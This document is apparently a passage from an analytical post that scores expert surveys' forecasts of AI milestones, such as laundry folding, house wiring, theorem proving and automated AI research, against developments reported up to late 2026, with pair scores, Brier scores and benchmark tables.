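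Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best general-purpose model it tested controlled a simulated humanoid successfully in 61 of 100 attempts. But clothes are floppy, unlike car parts, and houses vary more than production lines do.

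Nobody seems to have shown a robot that meets either survey item. The wiring item is almost certainly still unmet. The laundry item is less certain, because although a robot that folds well but too slowly doesn't meet it, a leading lab might be able to make such a robot fast enough within a year.

### A score for six items

The six items below follow the order of the 2023 forecasts. The first, fine-tuning, means training an existing language model a little further to improve its score on a benchmark.

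| Predicted place | Item | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tune an open-source language model | Yes |
| 2 | Fold laundry | Apparently not |
| 3 | Match the best Putnam entrants | Yes |
| 4 | Install the wiring in a new house | Apparently not |
| 5 | Prove publishable theorems | Probably |
| 6 | Solve a long-unsolved math problem | Very probably |

Four items have happened and two haven't, which gives eight pairs with a known order. The forecast is right about three of them (fine-tuning before laundry, fine-tuning before wiring, and the Putnam before wiring) and wrong about the other five. The score is (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25, which is slightly worse than guessing.

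The score is sensitive to which milestones count as reached. It rises to 0.2 if laundry counts and is 0.11 if the theorems don't. Six items are too few to show that respondents had no ability to rank milestones, and a different six would give a different score.

In every pair that respondents ordered wrongly, a mathematical task came before a physical task that they had expected to come first.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored

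The 2016 respondents did better over the first six and a half years after their survey. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of their 32 tasks by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So overall, their dates were not much too early or too late.

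Levermore also tested the order by randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks. This raised the score to 0.31, which suggests that respondents knew something about which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, so another shuffle could have given a somewhat different result.

The pair score is a second test on the same data. Pairing each of the 10 tasks that had happened with each of the 22 that hadn't makes 220 pairs. By respondents' median dates for an even chance of each task, 105 pairs were in the right order, 57 were in the wrong order and 58 were tied. The score is right pairs minus wrong pairs, divided by all untied pairs, which gives 48/162, or about 0.30. This is better than guessing but far from a reliable ranking.

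Forty of the 105 correct pairs come from four tasks that respondents had placed 20 or more years away: translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestselling novel, competing in the Putnam and proving publishable theorems. Respondents were right that these would take longer than transcribing speech or writing simple code. But they expected the Putnam and the theorems to take much longer than folding laundry or assembling any LEGO set, and that part of the ranking has matched events poorly. Levermore had already noted in 2023 that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

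These results call for caution. Levermore alone judged which tasks counted as achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 tasks, and included only public achievements. The Brier calculation also rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability a respondent had given. The good date forecasts came from the 2016 respondents, and the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across rounds.

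### The AI research tasks

Three of the tasks added in 2023 are parts of AI research, and respondents expected them in order of difficulty.

In the survey, AI had at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source model by 2028. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, for a smaller model called Luna. The news site The Decoder reported that Sol worked autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. The survey item is about an open-source model, so a closer match is PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents small language models to improve. According to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of such results, the best agents achieved gains of 25–28%, against 51% for models tuned by people. AI has still met the survey item, which requires only some improvement on a chosen benchmark.

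Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine learning study by 2035. The same summary reports that the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. CORE-Bench supplies the original code and data, which makes the work easier than starting from the paper alone. AI has probably reached the survey's milestone anyway, because it requires replicating only one study and agents have become much better at writing research code since then.

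Writing a conference-quality paper, which respondents expected by 2042, is the hardest of the three to judge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) lists two earlier attempts that came close:

- **AI Scientist-v2** submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and its makers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference.
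- **Zochi** produced a paper that the company behind it, Intology, reported as accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025. People helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in answering the reviewers, so it doesn't meet the condition of no further human input.

An accepted paper is also weaker evidence than it seems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

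### Whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using reviewers who already knew the answers. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, whose results it couldn't find online. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

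The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors complained that the data was poorly chosen and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. It also asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. It mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of changing the study.

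Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the outcome, and a second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, had nearly all the same failures.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving agents the chance to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best result was 15% of the human method's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one method, and agents might do much better or worse on others.

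Agents do better on the shorter jobs that make up a researcher's day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish such jobs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
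| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also vary a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that makes finished models available to users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which jobs they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The true improvement is larger than the measured rise if researchers now give agents harder jobs, and smaller if they have learned which jobs agents are good at.

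A 46% success rate is also further from automating the job than it sounds. If a project needed ten such jobs in a row and each succeeded independently, an agent would finish it unaided about 0.04% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because agents can retry and their failures probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but somebody still has to notice which jobs failed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks they spent four to eight hours on, and that people still set the company's research priorities.

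The models in the two research tests were a few months old by December 2026, but newer ones haven't closed the gap on related work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees. These results may not stay true for long, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly improving at the skills AI research requires.

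AI can't yet replace AI researchers. It hasn't reached HLMI either, since people are still better at AI research and house wiring. Events so far therefore don't show which will come first.

Within AI research, events have followed the order that respondents expected. AI managed fine-tuning and replication first, whether it has managed a conference paper is disputed, and it has not yet automated the full occupation. This is only mild evidence of the respondents' forecasting skill, because each step includes much of the work of the one before.

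### Forecasts for 2025

Another group of forecasters did well on AI benchmarks over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
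| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, so it was possible to foresee rapid progress in mathematics at least a year ahead. The forecast was accurate partly because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% while the survey was still fairly new. The forecasters also had a year of results that ESPAI's respondents didn't have in October 2023.

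These respondents were very different from ESPAI's. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it sooner, so the group's good benchmark forecasts aren't a reason to put more trust in its early dates for HLMI. People who expect similar scores next year can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, and Epoch AI cautions that a high score on it doesn't imply that AI can automate AI research.

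### What the errors in mathematics mean for "AI researcher"

Publishable theorems and the unsolved problem both seem to have taken about three years instead of the expected 22 and 27, so the expected waits were seven to nine times as long as the actual ones. If the forecast of more than 27 years for "AI researcher" is too long by the same factor, AI research could be automated before 2030.

That calculation applies the survey's largest errors to a different task, AI research. The 2016 forecast for laundry was too early, and using that error instead would push the date for "AI researcher" even later. Whether the calculation is informative depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics in the way that made the mathematics forecasts fail.

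AI has probably advanced quickly in mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check. A program like Lean can check an AI system's proof without an expensive experiment or an expert's opinion. Some AI research is also easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues cite several studies in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training efficiency of a small language model. Their own agents failed at the parts of research that take longer to check, such as deciding what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach.

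A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before 2026 someone considered three possibilities, with invented probabilities:

| Possibility | Before | Chance of the 2026 mathematics results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for intellectual work are about right | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| They are much too late for all intellectual work | 25% | 50% | 42% |
| They are much too late only for work that is easy to check | 25% | 50% | 42% |

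(The 10% matches the 2016 median chance of publishable theorems within ten years. The last column doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The late date for "AI researcher" could still be right under the first and third possibilities, whose combined probability falls from 75% to 58%. On these numbers, the mathematics results make it much less likely that respondents were good at dating intellectual work, but they don't help distinguish between the other two explanations.

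The replication task is more directly relevant to the question because it is part of an AI researcher's job. AI probably became able to do it about nine years before the forecast date, which gives further reason to doubt the late date for the whole job. But agents have so far done badly at whole projects, which are the part of the job that best explains why someone would forecast a late date.

Respondents in 2023 expected a robot to wire a house before AI could write a conference-quality machine learning paper on its own. The next useful test is which happens first. If the paper does, and experts who know the subject agree that it deserves acceptance, respondents will have made the same mistake about open-ended AI research that they made about mathematics.
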